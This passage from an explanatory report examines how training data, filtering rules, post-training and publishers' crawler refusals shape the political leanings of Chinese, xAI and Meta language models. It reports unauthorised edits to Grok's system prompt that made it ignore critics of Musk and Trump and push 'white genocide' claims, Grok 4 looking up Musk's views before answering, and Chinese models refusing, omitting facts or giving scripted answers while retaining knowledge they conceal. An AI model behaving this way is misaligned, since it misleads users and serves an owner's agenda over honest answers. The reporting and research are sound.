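The company must then filter all the data it has kept. The State Administration for Market Regulation suggests using a library of at least 10,000 keywords, with at least 200 for each of the eight risks listed above, and updating it at least once a week. Chinese developers' lists are meant to find political writing, which C4's word list removed by accident.

TC260 had also prohibited training on any information that China blocks under its cybersecurity rules. Taken literally, this rule would exclude Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China has blocked since 2015. The data section of the 2025 standard has no such clause, though developers must still filter any data they take from blocked sites.

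A company that uses foreign data must combine it "reasonably" with domestic data. "Foreign" means from outside the mainland, so data from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan counts as foreign. The companion standard applies this requirement to each batch of training data. Neither standard sets a ratio, so a company could probably defend almost any mixture that contains some mainland text. But the rule only pushes companies to use more text from the mainland, where censors have already removed some views and the state has scripted some of the news.

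The companion standard also requires each source to supply at least 1% of the data of its type, such as all text in one language. Taken literally, this allows at most 100 sources per language, a limit that companies could not meet if every website counted separately. The standard's assessment section refers to each *kind* of source, so the drafters may have meant broad groups like websites and data suppliers. A company could also comply by treating a whole web archive as one source. The 5% limit would then apply to the archive's average, so no newspaper in it could fail on its own.

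### The tests before release

The State Administration for Market Regulation sets these tests for the finished dataset and the model:

| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items per medium | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to questions designed to produce risky content | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
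| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The pass marks for data allow more failing text than they seem to. Up to 2% of items may fail the software check, which in a corpus of 10 trillion tokens is 200 billion tokens if those items are of average length. A model could learn a great deal about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests from far less than that.

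The last test stops a company from making its model refuse every question about China. The questions the model should answer must include some about China's political system, beliefs, image and history. Deleting pages from the corpus won't teach the model acceptable answers to these. The standard suggests fine-tuning, a form of post-training, on examples that people have labelled for safety.

### The government's reasons

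*《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, a set of official answers to journalists' questions about the 2023 Measures, gives the government's three reasons for them. The first was to carry out instructions from Xi Jinping and the Party leadership to develop AI and guard against its risks. The second was that the technology had brought problems, including false information, misuse of personal data and discrimination. The third was to apply existing laws on cybersecurity, data and privacy, and to protect national security and the public interest.

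Several of these aims are common elsewhere, and much of the checklist deals with privacy and copyright. These aims don't explain why a true statement should count as a risk if it makes China look bad. The companion standard's drafters also give a technical reason for regulating data. They say training data "directly determines" how safe a model's output is. Audits of Chinese models provide some evidence on whether this is true of political output.

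### What Chinese models refuse and get wrong

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics, generally 100 times each. They took the subjects from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events that China's censors had suppressed. For answers in Chinese, they measured how often each model refused and how often its response was completely inaccurate, meaning it left out the key facts or got them wrong.

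| Model | Refused | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan (2023) | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek (2025) | 36% | 22% |
| Ernie Bot (2023) | 32% | about 18% |
| ChatGLM (2023) | 10% | about 9% |
| American models | 0–3% | 6–10% |

BaiChuan's low error rate may make it look more accurate than it is, since a model that refuses most questions has fewer chances to get one wrong. Some errors were made-up facts, as when one Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. Others were omissions. A model asked about internet censorship left out the Great Firewall and wrote that the government manages the internet lawfully. Chinese models also gave shorter answers on average, even when they didn't refuse.

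The supplement to *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* reports that BaiChuan most often refused questions about democratic movements, followed by ethnic issues such as the treatment of Uyghurs and Tibetans. It seldom refused questions about China's leaders and policies. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so weak technology can't be the main reason for the refusals.

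ChatGLM refused least of the Chinese models and was the only one released before the 2023 Measures took effect. That suggests regulation matters, but ChatGLM came from a university, which could also explain the difference. Pan and Xu say their study doesn't prove that regulation caused the refusals. Three of their four Chinese models date from 2023.

Newer tests support part of the result. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) used 50 factual claims critical of China to test 19 models' willingness to help with political content. Ten of the models treated these claims much like other political claims, but *InfoOps Bench* attributes part of two Chinese labs' low compliance to censorship. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models and found that the overall gap in political refusals between Chinese and American models depended on which ones it included. Its firmer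 result is that Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse a request set in China than the same request set in a foreign democracy or a fictional place.

### Is it the data or the post-training?

A Chinese model could fail to describe the Tiananmen protests because its developer removed the subject from the training data, because post-training taught it not to answer, or because separate software blocked the reply. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 646 sensitive topics through the company's own service and found that separate software blocked some requests, which returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk".

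DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of many of their models, so anyone can run these models on their own computers, without the company's blocking software. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) reports that earlier work using this approach traced R1's censorship to the weights themselves. Blocking software therefore can't be the whole explanation. But pretraining and post-training both change the weights, so the censorship could have come from either stage or both.

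Pan and Xu found a modest gap between models' refusal rates in Chinese and in English. If censored Chinese text were the main cause of refusals, models should refuse far more often in Chinese, so the finding is evidence against inherited censorship as the whole cause. The developer's own filtering could still be a cause, because the rules require companies to filter their English data too.

*R1dacted* (2025) collected 10,030 prompts that DeepSeek's R1 censors and gave them to DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model built on the same base model. V3 gave a stock pro-China reply to 12.9% of them and refused another 0.5%. The two models had the same pretraining, so the difference in censorship must have arisen later. The comparison exaggerates that difference, though, because *R1dacted* used only prompts that R1 censors.

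Researchers have also shown that some models have learned facts they usually don't state. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, wrote 90 questions on subjects such as Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, and compiled over 1,500 relevant facts. Alibaba's Qwen3 models often gave false answers but occasionally gave correct ones. They stated more of the facts when the team removed the formatting that marks a conversation and had them continue plain text, or trained them on honest answers about unrelated subjects. A model can't recall a specific detail, such as a protest symbol, if its developer removed every mention of it from the training data, so Alibaba's filters must have let a good deal through.

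The Chinese model GLM-Z1 seems to have kept this knowledge too. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that the model answered all 32 sensitive prompts accurately in English but refused in Chinese to answer those about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compares Qwen2.5's base model with its instruction-trained version by training the base model to match the other's internal activity on harmless text. The match carried over to other subjects but broke down on sensitive questions about China. The same procedure showed no such gap for Meta's Llama 2. The paper doesn't claim that Alibaba created the difference on purpose, but the result agrees with Bladon and Bent's finding that Qwen2.5 clearly favoured China only after post-training.

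The pattern of refusals also looks more like a learned policy than missing knowledge. Liu, Yu and colleagues found that Chinese models refused requests to help organise people more often than requests that only expressed opinions, even when the activity was peaceful and supported the government. Training data full of favourable reports about patriotic rallies would be unlikely to teach a model to refuse to help organise one. Political scientists have found that Chinese social media censors similarly remove calls to collective action more consistently than criticism.

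Post-training therefore explains much of what these audits measure, and the release tests give companies a direct reason to do it. The tests also penalise models for refusing ordinary questions about China, so a company may do better with a model that answers in approved terms than with one that declines. An audit that counts only refusals would miss a shift from refusals to approved answers.

The effect of the data rules is harder to see. Casademunt and colleagues preferred questions that Qwen3 sometimes answered correctly, so their test can't show how many facts the models never learned. They also noticed that a version of R1 built by training Meta's Llama on R1's output gave false answers much less often than R1 itself. Llama's pretraining may explain the difference, or the R1 output may have contained too little political content to pass on the censorship.

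## What happened when developers set out to change a model's politics?

Chinese developers filter their data for political content because regulators require it. In 2025 two American companies, xAI and Meta, set out to change their models' politics, though no regulator required them to. Both blamed those politics on the text that models learn from. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, proposed rewriting that text. Meta announced that its new model was already more balanced but explained little about how it had done this.

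### The answer that annoyed Musk

In June 2025, a user of Musk's social network X asked xAI's chatbot Grok about political violence. Grok replied that more of it had come from the right than from the left since 2016. Musk called this "objectively false" and accused Grok of "parroting legacy media". Gold, in *Elon Musk isn’t happy with his AI chatbot*, notes that Grok had cited government sources such as the Department of Homeland Security. According to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), Grok's answer was accurate, and the right had been responsible for more of the violence since at least 2001.

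Conservative users were complaining about Grok too. VentureBeat reports that Musk announced his plan for a new version in reply to one of them, an influential account that objected to Grok's supposed liberal bias. The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"* reports that xAI planned first to build a version of Grok with "advanced reasoning", called Grok 3.5 or perhaps Grok 4. That model would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and xAI would then retrain on the result. Musk's reason was that any model trained on uncorrected data contains "far too much garbage".

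He also asked X users to post "divisive facts" for the training, by which he meant things that are "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". PolitiFact found many false claims among the replies, including that Michelle Obama is a man and that COVID-19 vaccines caused millions of unexplained deaths. To remove these, xAI would have needed a fact-checker that it trusted more than its users and the news media.

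### Arguments for and against the plan

The plan starts from the fair point that web text contains many errors and isn't politically neutral. Dan Neely, who runs a company that protects celebrities from deepfakes, told Gold that much of the internet's content "already has a certain bent". Ceron and colleagues offer some support for this, having found that left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in several open corpora. Rewriting is also more precise than filtering. A filter can only keep or drop a page, whereas a good rewriting model could correct one wrong date and leave the rest alone.

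Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, told Gold that Musk was trying to make a model that reflects his own beliefs. Frosst expected this to make Grok worse for anyone who doesn't share them, and said retraining from scratch would take a lot of time and money. He also said the model would "almost certainly" get worse, because xAI would be removing a lot of data and adding a bias. Frosst competes with xAI, and whether this last prediction holds depends on how much xAI rewrites. Political documents are a small part of most corpora, so changing only those might not affect Grok's coding or mathematics at all.

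A more serious problem is that the plan is circular. Grok had already learned from the existing text when it gave the answer Musk rejected, so the same model would probably leave that claim in if it checked the corpus for errors. To get the claim deleted, xAI would first have to change Grok's judgement through post-training or instructions, and the rewritten corpus would then pass that change on to the next model. The rewriting wouldn't add any evidence about who commits political violence. One of Gold's unnamed sources says Musk accepts his advisers' warning that xAI can't simply make Grok share his opinions.

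### How a model rewrites a corpus

Developers often have a model rewrite training text for reasons unrelated to politics. They may want to tidy a badly formatted page, turn terse notes into a clear explanation, or make several versions of a useful document so that the next model isn't trained repeatedly on the same wording. For example, Ai2 used rewritten mathematics text for Olmo 3.

The developer splits documents into passages short enough for the model to read and adds an instruction to each, such as "rewrite this as an encyclopaedia article and keep every fact". The model writes a new version of each passage. Software may then discard versions that are too short or differ too much from the original. The developer trains the next model on the new text, with or without the originals.

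Rewriting a whole corpus takes a lot of computing power because a model has to generate every token again. At a million tokens per second, rewriting 10 trillion tokens would take about 116 days. Developers therefore have good reason to rewrite only parts of the corpus, and choosing those parts is another curation decision.

The rewriting model's habits can pass to its successor in several ways. The simplest is omission. Suppose a corpus contains equally many points for and against rent control, and the model keeps 95% of the points on one side but only 85% of those on the other. If each new model has the same habit and rewrites the text again, then after n rounds

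new ratio = old ratio × (0.95 / 0.85)ⁿ.

One round raises the ratio from 1.0 to 1.12, and four rounds raise it to 1.56, or 61% against 39%. The arithmetic is the same as for filters, but the change is harder to detect because it alters the contents of documents without removing any. An auditor who counted articles by outlet would find nothing missing. Searches for shared wording, like the one Waight and colleagues used to find Chinese state news, would miss text that a model had paraphrased.

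Using a single model to rewrite the training data also makes errors more uniform. A thousand authors make different mistakes, so a model trained on all their pages can learn which claims most of them agree on. But if the rewriting model wrongly classifies a claim as false, it may delete the claim from every page, and the next model can't learn it from those pages. Adding "missing" context carries a similar risk, because the rewriting model draws on what it learned in its own training and may repeat errors from it.

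Liu and colleagues trained smaller models on partisan models' answers and found that a model can pass on its slant even when the text contains no explicit opinions. Developers can limit all these effects by keeping the original documents in the corpus, having the model look up sources, or using several unrelated models. Telling a model to preserve every fact is also safer than telling it to remove falsehoods, because it leaves less to the model's judgement.

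### Grokipedia

Grokipedia, an encyclopaedia written by Grok, is the closest thing to Musk's plan that outsiders can inspect. xAI launched it on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. Musk had described the method at a conference that September, saying Grok would look at a source such as a Wikipedia page, decide what was true, partly true, false or missing, and rewrite the page accordingly (Fortune, 2025). *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026) quotes him as saying that programmers told Grok to go through Wikipedia's million most popular articles and "add, modify, and delete".

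Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found that over half of Grokipedia's entries largely follow Wikipedia. Grok made heavier changes to a smaller group of entries, often on sensitive topics. *What did Elon change?* (2025), which compares the two encyclopaedias, likewise found that articles on elected officials and controversial topics differed more from Wikipedia than other articles did. It also found that Grok concentrated its rewriting on Wikipedia's highest-quality articles, especially biographies and articles on politics, society and history.

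Grokipedia's changes to Wikipedia's text often made the sourcing worse. PolitiFact found that where the wording differed, the new text lacked supporting citations or introduced misleading or opinionated claims, and that Grok often removed context. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta, who studies online influence, cites an Indicator analysis in which nearly 22% of Grokipedia articles relied on "blacklisted" sources, compared with 2.0% on Wikipedia. She says her own Grokipedia entry originally falsely claimed that her team at Stanford had censored 22 million tweets during the 2020 election.

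Grok also seems to rely on different kinds of source. A writer in Prospect counted 23 links to his own website among the 98 citations in his Grokipedia entry, compared with three out of 29 on Wikipedia. He suggests that Grokipedia gives more weight to what people publish about themselves than to news organisations it treats as biased. That would benefit anyone with their own website, whatever their politics.

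Adair, a journalism professor who founded PolitiFact, found 32 errors in the entry about him and judged that Grok had made up only seven of them. Another entry merged him with a baseball player of the same name. Sanger, in *Grokipedia*, traced several mistakes in an early version to bad sources that Grok had used uncritically. A model that reasons better might catch more of these mistakes, but it would still have to choose which sources to rely on.

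Adair also praised Grok for finding details in obscure parts of the web, and he thinks it can add balance to articles that need it. Wikipedia's entry on him contains no criticism of his work. That omission supports Musk's claim that existing text leaves things out, though it doesn't show that Grok fills the gaps fairly.

### The encyclopaedia that stopped updating

Readers can't edit Grokipedia directly, but they can suggest changes, which Grok accepts or rejects. By early 2026 Grok was also making most of the suggestions, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026).

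In *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, DiResta and Robertson (2026) examined 34,519 pages with about 225,000 suggested edits. They found almost no decisions after 24 April 2026, and 13,002 suggestions were still waiting. The articles also seemed to have stopped changing. DiResta and Robertson compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after that date and found no changes to the articles. SpaceX's entry still did not mention that the company had sold shares to the public in June.

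Factual corrections made up 97% of the suggestions, and Grok had been accepting about three quarters of them, so spam doesn't explain the halt. DiResta and Robertson could not tell whether xAI was preparing a major revision or had abandoned the project. Adair reports that updates resumed in late September, but in November he still found many articles out of date.

Grokipedia also reaches people who never visit it. DiResta and Robertson cite a March 2026 analysis that found about 356,000 citations of the site across AI systems, most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. That is about 1.4% of Wikipedia's 25 million. These citations come from retrieval, so they aren't evidence that the chatbots learned from Grokipedia in training.

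### Did xAI retrain Grok on rewritten text?

No public evidence shows that xAI retrained Grok on a rewritten corpus. Grok 4 came out on 9 July 2025, only weeks after Musk described the plan. Under that plan, Grok 4 would do the rewriting, so any effect would appear in later versions.

xAI has published short descriptions of the data for several of these:

- In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the company lists public internet data, data from third parties, users and contractors, and "internally generated data". It says it applied standard filtering, such as removing duplicates.
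- xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) has a single sentence on pretraining data, with a similar list.
- SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), published under the company's new name, also has one sentence on its sources, and gives January 2026 as the cutoff for pretraining.

None of these descriptions mentions Grokipedia or a rewritten corpus, but "internally generated data" could include web pages that Grok had rewritten.

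The most detailed account is a summary that EU law requires. The July 2026 version, xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), said only that the company's own models generated data for "targeted training objectives". The August update, SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), names Grok 4.3 as one of those models and says they add data where specialised material is scarce. It lists publicly available internet content as the main source. That fits the ordinary use of machine-written text much better than a wholesale rewrite. But xAI, which has sued over California's disclosure law, discloses so little that a partial rewrite of political or historical text could go unmentioned.

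Grok may still have learned from Grokipedia. xAI's crawler collected pages until June 2026, eight months after the encyclopaedia went online, and other developers could have collected it too. In a Lawfare discussion, DiResta asked whether its text is entering training data. Even if all of the roughly six million articles now in Grokipedia were as long as the 5,600-word entry on Adair, they would total about 45 billion tokens, less than half a percent of a 10-trillion-token corpus. A developer could increase that share by repeating the articles, and they could matter more for obscure people about whom little else has been written.

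In August 2026, Musk told SpaceX staff that Grok would train on internal company data and inherit employees' thoughts, ideas and beliefs, according to Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Staff Grok Will Be Trained On Their Work* (2026). SpaceX has not specified which data it will use. Engineering messages probably contain little about political issues such as tax policy, so any political effect is hard to predict.

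### Grok's political scores

Grok was the only one of the eight models in *PoliticsBench* to score near the centre, as one would expect if xAI had succeeded in moving it away from the left. But the comparison included only one version of Grok, so it can't show that Grok moved. Post-training or a system prompt could also produce the same score without any change to the pretraining data.

xAI's own tests add little on this point. The reports on Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20 cover honesty and flattery but give no score for political slant. The Grok 4.5 card lists a test of "epistemic bias", but a developer's test of a finished model can't show which stage of training was responsible for the result.

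In one flattery test, xAI gave Grok 4.20 pairs of conversations in which users held opposite beliefs, for instance about whether aliens are real, and checked whether its responses differed substantially. They did in 35% of pairs, almost the same as for Grok 4. If this also happens with political questions, a single average doesn't show how much Grok's position depends on the user's beliefs.

### Changes that took effect in hours

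Some of Grok's best-known political failures in 2025 did not come from new training data. In February, an xAI employee changed Grok's system prompt to make it ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. The Decoder reports that xAI called the change unauthorised and reversed it.

In May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had modified Grok's prompt without permission at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the behaviour stopped within a few hours.

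Grok 4 had a different problem. It searched for Musk's opinions before answering some political questions, including ones about Israel and Palestine. xAI said it had spotted problems with the model after release and "immediately investigated & mitigated" them (Fortune, 2025). A company can fix a retrieval problem like this without a new pretraining run.

Changing the corpus is much slower. The developer has to rewrite the text, train on it and test the result, and there is no single line to delete if the model's answers turn out badly. Outsiders are also less likely to notice the change. Users spotted the South Africa claims at once because they appeared in conversations about other subjects, but a model that had never learned a fact would just leave it out.

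However, the effect of a prompt depends partly on the model's training data. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI apologised. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, told CNN that a model can only talk about conspiracy theories if it has trained on them, and named the forum 4chan as a possible source. This explains how a few lines of instructions can bring out material that was already in the model. It isn't evidence that xAI used unusually extreme data, since most large web corpora contain some conspiracy theories. Other experts pointed to reinforcement learning and to the personality xAI had given Grok.

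### Meta's claim for Llama 4

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, two months before Musk's announcement, it said that all leading language models "historically have leaned left" on debated political and social topics. It blamed the kinds of training data available on the internet. Slashdot's *Meta Says Llama 4 Targets Left-Leaning Bias* quotes Meta's goal of making sure that Llama can "understand and articulate both sides of a contentious issue".

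Meta reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of questions on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3, and that it refused one side but not the other on fewer than 1% of questions. Meta also said that Llama 4 answered with a "strong political lean" about half as often as Llama 3.3, at a rate comparable to Grok's.

The first two results concern refusals. They matter because a model that writes an essay for one party but declines to write one for the other is unfair. But a model can answer every question and still favour the same side each time. Only the third result measures the content of the answers, and it is given as half of an unstated rate, which could be large or small. Meta did not publish the questions or explain how it graded the answers, so nobody else could repeat the test.

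The comparison with Grok also shows how little people agree on what counts as balanced. Meta cited Grok as a favourable point of comparison in April, and by June Musk was complaining that Grok repeated the legacy media's views.

Meta blamed the problem on training data but did not say that it had changed the data in response. Its model card describes the pretraining text only in general terms, as a mix of public data, licensed data and material from Meta's own products. Meta's suggested system prompt for Llama 4 tells the model not to refuse political prompts, which would by itself reduce refusals. Post-training could account for the rest, since experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest that a few thousand examples can change a model's partisan answers a great deal.

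Critics mostly objected to Meta's aim. Slashdot's summary of a report by the news site 404 Media points out that researchers have long documented bias concerning race, gender and nationality, whereas Meta treated bias mainly as a matter of left and right. Several Slashdot readers, usually citing climate change, argued that some answers look left-leaning only because the facts favour them, so "correcting" them would create a bias. Another reader asked how anyone could verify the claim. One defended Meta's goal, arguing that a mature adult can explain a view they don't hold.

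Whether the objection about facts applies depends on which questions Meta asked. Presenting both sides is reasonable when the question is how high taxes should be, but it would mislead users if the question were whether the climate is warming. Without the list of questions, outsiders can't tell how many were of each kind.

### What outsiders can check

The two companies described similar problems but left very different evidence behind.

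| | xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Stated aim | Delete errors and add missing information, after complaints of left-leaning answers | Remove a left-leaning bias and present both sides |
| Stated method | Have Grok rewrite the corpus, then retrain on it | No specific change to the data |
| Evidence of effect | A near-neutral score in *PoliticsBench*, with no earlier Grok for comparison | Meta's own comparison with Llama 3.3 |
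| Access for outsiders | Finished models through an API, and Grokipedia's text | Downloadable weights, including base models |

Meta's claim is easier to investigate than Musk's, although Musk was more specific about his method. Researchers can download the base models of Llama 3 and Llama 4 and ask both the same political questions, without a system prompt or assistant training affecting the answers. If the two base models lean equally far left but the finished Llama 4 leans less far left, Meta probably made the change in post-training. If the Llama 4 base model has moved toward the centre, the data becomes a more likely cause, though the two models also differ in size and design.

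Researchers can't do the same with Grok 4.5, because its base model isn't public. Grokipedia offers a partial substitute, since anyone can compare its articles with the Wikipedia pages they came from. A researcher could list facts that Grok deleted from those pages and ask successive versions of Grok about them with search turned off. If newer versions got questions wrong that older ones got right, that would suggest that xAI had trained on rewritten text and dropped the originals.

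## How do publishers' refusals and licensing deals change the political mix?

xAI and Meta both blamed the available text for their models' politics. Publishers control much of that text, and since 2023 many of them have told AI developers to stop collecting it. If one political side's newspapers refuse more often than the other's, new corpora will tilt toward the side that stays open before any developer has applied a filter.

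### How a website refuses

Most sites that refuse AI crawlers do so in their robots.txt file. Each set of rules in the file names a crawler and lists the parts of the site that crawler may not visit. The lines below block GPTBot, which OpenAI uses to collect training data, from a whole site. They still allow ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages when someone asks ChatGPT a question.

```
User-agent: GPTBot
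Disallow: /

User-agent: ChatGPT-User
Allow: /
```

A site owner who wants to keep out AI developers but not search engines has to know the name of every AI crawler, and few do. Deck (2026), in *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots*, cites a database of more than 2,000 AI-related bots, of which most English-language news publishers refuse only a fraction. Some publishers therefore refuse every crawler that isn't on an approved list. Dow Jones, which publishes the Journal, started doing this in May 2026, and about 2% of 1,000 leading English-language publishers now do the same.

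The file cannot block a crawler, so compliance is voluntary. In tests published by 2025, the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed it, but Deck reports that Perplexity, an AI search company, used undeclared crawlers to get around it. A publisher can also set its server to block crawlers. This works only if the server recognises the crawler, and it may block a company's search engine along with its training crawler.

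With a strict paywall, the server sends the full article only to subscribers, while with a looser one it sends the article to everyone and a script in the browser hides the text from non-subscribers. A licence is a contract in which a developer pays for access to articles, whether to train on them, quote them in a chatbot's answers, or both.

### How quickly the refusals spread

In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) audited 14,000 web domains that supplied text to the open corpora C4, RefinedWeb and the original Dolma, and tracked changes in each site's rules with archived copies of its robots.txt. In April 2023, about 1% of the text in these corpora came from domains that fully refused at least one AI-related crawler. A year later the share was 5–7%. Among the largest domains it rose from under 3% to 20–33%, and among news sites in that group from 3% to nearly 45%.

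The 45% includes sites that refused only OpenAI, so not every developer lost nearly half of the news. OpenAI was refused far more than anyone else. In C4's largest domains, sites refusing OpenAI's crawlers supplied 25.9% of the text, compared with 13.3% for Common Crawl and 4.1% for Meta. Many site owners had probably never heard of the other crawlers. A developer whose crawler few sites blocked by name could still collect a good deal of mainstream news.

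Sites' terms of service were much stricter than their robots.txt files. About 45% of C4's text came from sites whose terms restricted crawling or AI use, but most crawlers don't check those terms.

Newer counts cover different sets of sites, so they don't form a single trend. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found that 10.6% of the million most visited websites fully refused GPTBot in August and September 2025, as did 25.2% of the top thousand. *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index (Nov 25, 2026)* (AnswerIndex, 2026) found that 17.8% of 6,368 leading sites with a readable robots.txt refused Common Crawl and 16.8% refused GPTBot.

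Refusals also vary by country and type of outlet. Fletcher (2024), in *How many news websites block AI crawlers?*, found that 79% of the most widely used American news sites blocked OpenAI's crawlers at the end of 2023, compared with 20% of those in Mexico and Poland. Fletcher also found that newspapers and magazines with print editions blocked them more often than broadcasters or online-only outlets did.

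### Which side refuses more?

The best-known evidence of a political gap in blocking comes from a 2024 Wired article using data from Originality AI, a company that detects machine-written text. According to Best of AI's *Most top news sites block AI bots*, a summary of the article, over 88% of top-ranked American news outlets blocked AI crawlers, but none of the leading right-wing outlets surveyed, including Fox News, did. Some of these outlets told Wired that allowing the crawlers had been a mistake. Others were considering how to use that access to counter what they saw as political bias in AI.

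That survey is partly out of date. Fox News began refusing eight training crawlers between 19 and 25 November 2026, according to AnswerIndex. News Corp, which owns the conservative New York Post as well as Dow Jones, is one of the strictest publishers. Its chief executive, Robert Thomson, says it will sue AI companies that won't pay. Commercial interest seems to explain this better than ideology does, since a publisher that sells subscriptions or licences has more to lose from free copying.

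Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. Among sites with a valid robots.txt, 60.0% of the reputable ones refused at least one AI crawler, up from 23% in September 2023, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The researchers suggest that misinformation sites may lack the awareness, technical skill or desire to keep crawlers out. Popularity alone doesn't explain the gap, though the two groups behaved similarly among the most visited sites.

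The gap nearly disappeared in another test, in which the researchers requested homepages under the name of Anthropic's crawler, ClaudeBot. 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites refused the requests. Under another name associated with Anthropic, 18.0% and 10.2% did. Misinformation sites are therefore less open than their robots.txt files suggest. The comparison also doesn't measure a left-right difference, because the reputable group included only outlets rated near the political centre or pro-science.

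To measure political leaning, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sorted 3,668 news outlets by Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings. They separately sorted about 15,200 websites of all kinds by whether registered Democrats or Republicans had shared their links on Twitter.

| Group | Share refusing GPTBot |
|---|---|
| News outlets rated neutral | 58.0% |
| News outlets rated left-leaning | 19.6% |
| News outlets rated right-leaning | 4.1% |
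| Websites with a politically balanced audience | 18.5% |
| Websites with a strongly Democratic audience | 7.3% |
| Websites with a strongly Republican audience | 7.0% |

On both measures, the political centre refuses much more than either side. Only the first shows a gap between left and right. The pass-rate rule gives a rough upper limit on how much that gap could matter. If all the partisan documents in Dolma 3 came from news outlets, and every refusal removed an outlet's documents entirely, the ratio of left to right would fall from 1.77 to

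1.77 × (0.804 / 0.959) = 1.48.

Left-leaning documents would still outnumber right-leaning ones by about three to two. The audience-based figures would leave the ratio almost unchanged.

### More partisan text from both sides

The share of centrist text may already be falling in FineWeb, the open web dataset. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report that strongly partisan websites supplied 27.7% of the text in its 2020 release and 31.0% in its 2025 release, presumably counting only sites whose political leaning they knew. They don't claim that publishers' refusals caused the rise.

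The size of the rise is about what refusals would produce. Treat the rest of the text as balanced, and suppose that partisan sites pass at 93% and balanced ones at 81.5%, as in the table. The partisan share would then become

(0.277 × 0.93) / (0.277 × 0.93 + 0.723 × 0.815) = 30.4%.

The match may be partly coincidence, because the calculation treats all websites as equally large and uses refusals of GPTBot, whereas FineWeb depends on Common Crawl's crawler. Websites also open, close and change how much they publish over five years.

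More partisan text on both sides could change the associations a model learns, even if it doesn't push the model left or right. In the 2025 release, the words that stood out alongside "immigrant" were "Republicans", "border" and "detention" on strongly left-leaning sites, and "illegal", "border" and "Trump" on strongly right-leaning ones. A model trained on less writing from the centre has fewer examples of other ways to discuss immigration.

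### What licences put back

A licence can restore to one developer what robots.txt has taken from all of them. These are some of the main deals that news organisations and AI developers have announced:

| Developer | News organisations |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | News Corp (Wall Street Journal, New York Post, The Times), Axel Springer (Bild), Washington Post, Le Monde, Associated Press, Financial Times, Guardian |
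| Amazon | New York Times |
| Meta | CNN, Fox News, USA Today, Daily Caller, Washington Examiner, Le Monde |

The News Corp deal is worth more than $250 million, according to Deck. For OpenAI, these licences probably offset part of the imbalance, because they bring back large mainstream newspapers, which refuse most often. The licensed papers also differ politically, as the New York Post and Bild lean right and the Guardian leans left. Meta's list includes several conservative outlets, but Meta presented those deals as a way to bring current news into its chatbot, so they may have no effect on training.

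Licences also widen the differences between developers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the Wall Street Journal, the New York Post, The Times, Bild, the Washington Post and Le Monde admitted OpenAI's crawlers while refusing other popular ones. A small company or a university that can't pay goes without their new articles. Datasets built from Common Crawl, which researchers use to study the politics of training data, also become less representative of what OpenAI trains on.

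Training is also becoming a smaller part of AI licensing deals, according to Rob Kelly, an analyst who has logged 99 of them and was interviewed in The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). If he is right, newer deals will affect what chatbots look up more than what models learn.

The courts could change the value of all these licences. PayAuthors (2026) reports in *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* that in October 2026 the New York Times, The Intercept and other publishers were still arguing that OpenAI and Microsoft had no right to train on their articles without permission. If the publishers lose, American developers will have less reason to pay to train on news. If the publishers win, developers may have to license news or leave it out, and the choice of which publishers to pay will matter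 much more. Tobitt (2026) reports in *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* that Canadian publishers have also sued Anthropic.

### The dispute over paywalled articles

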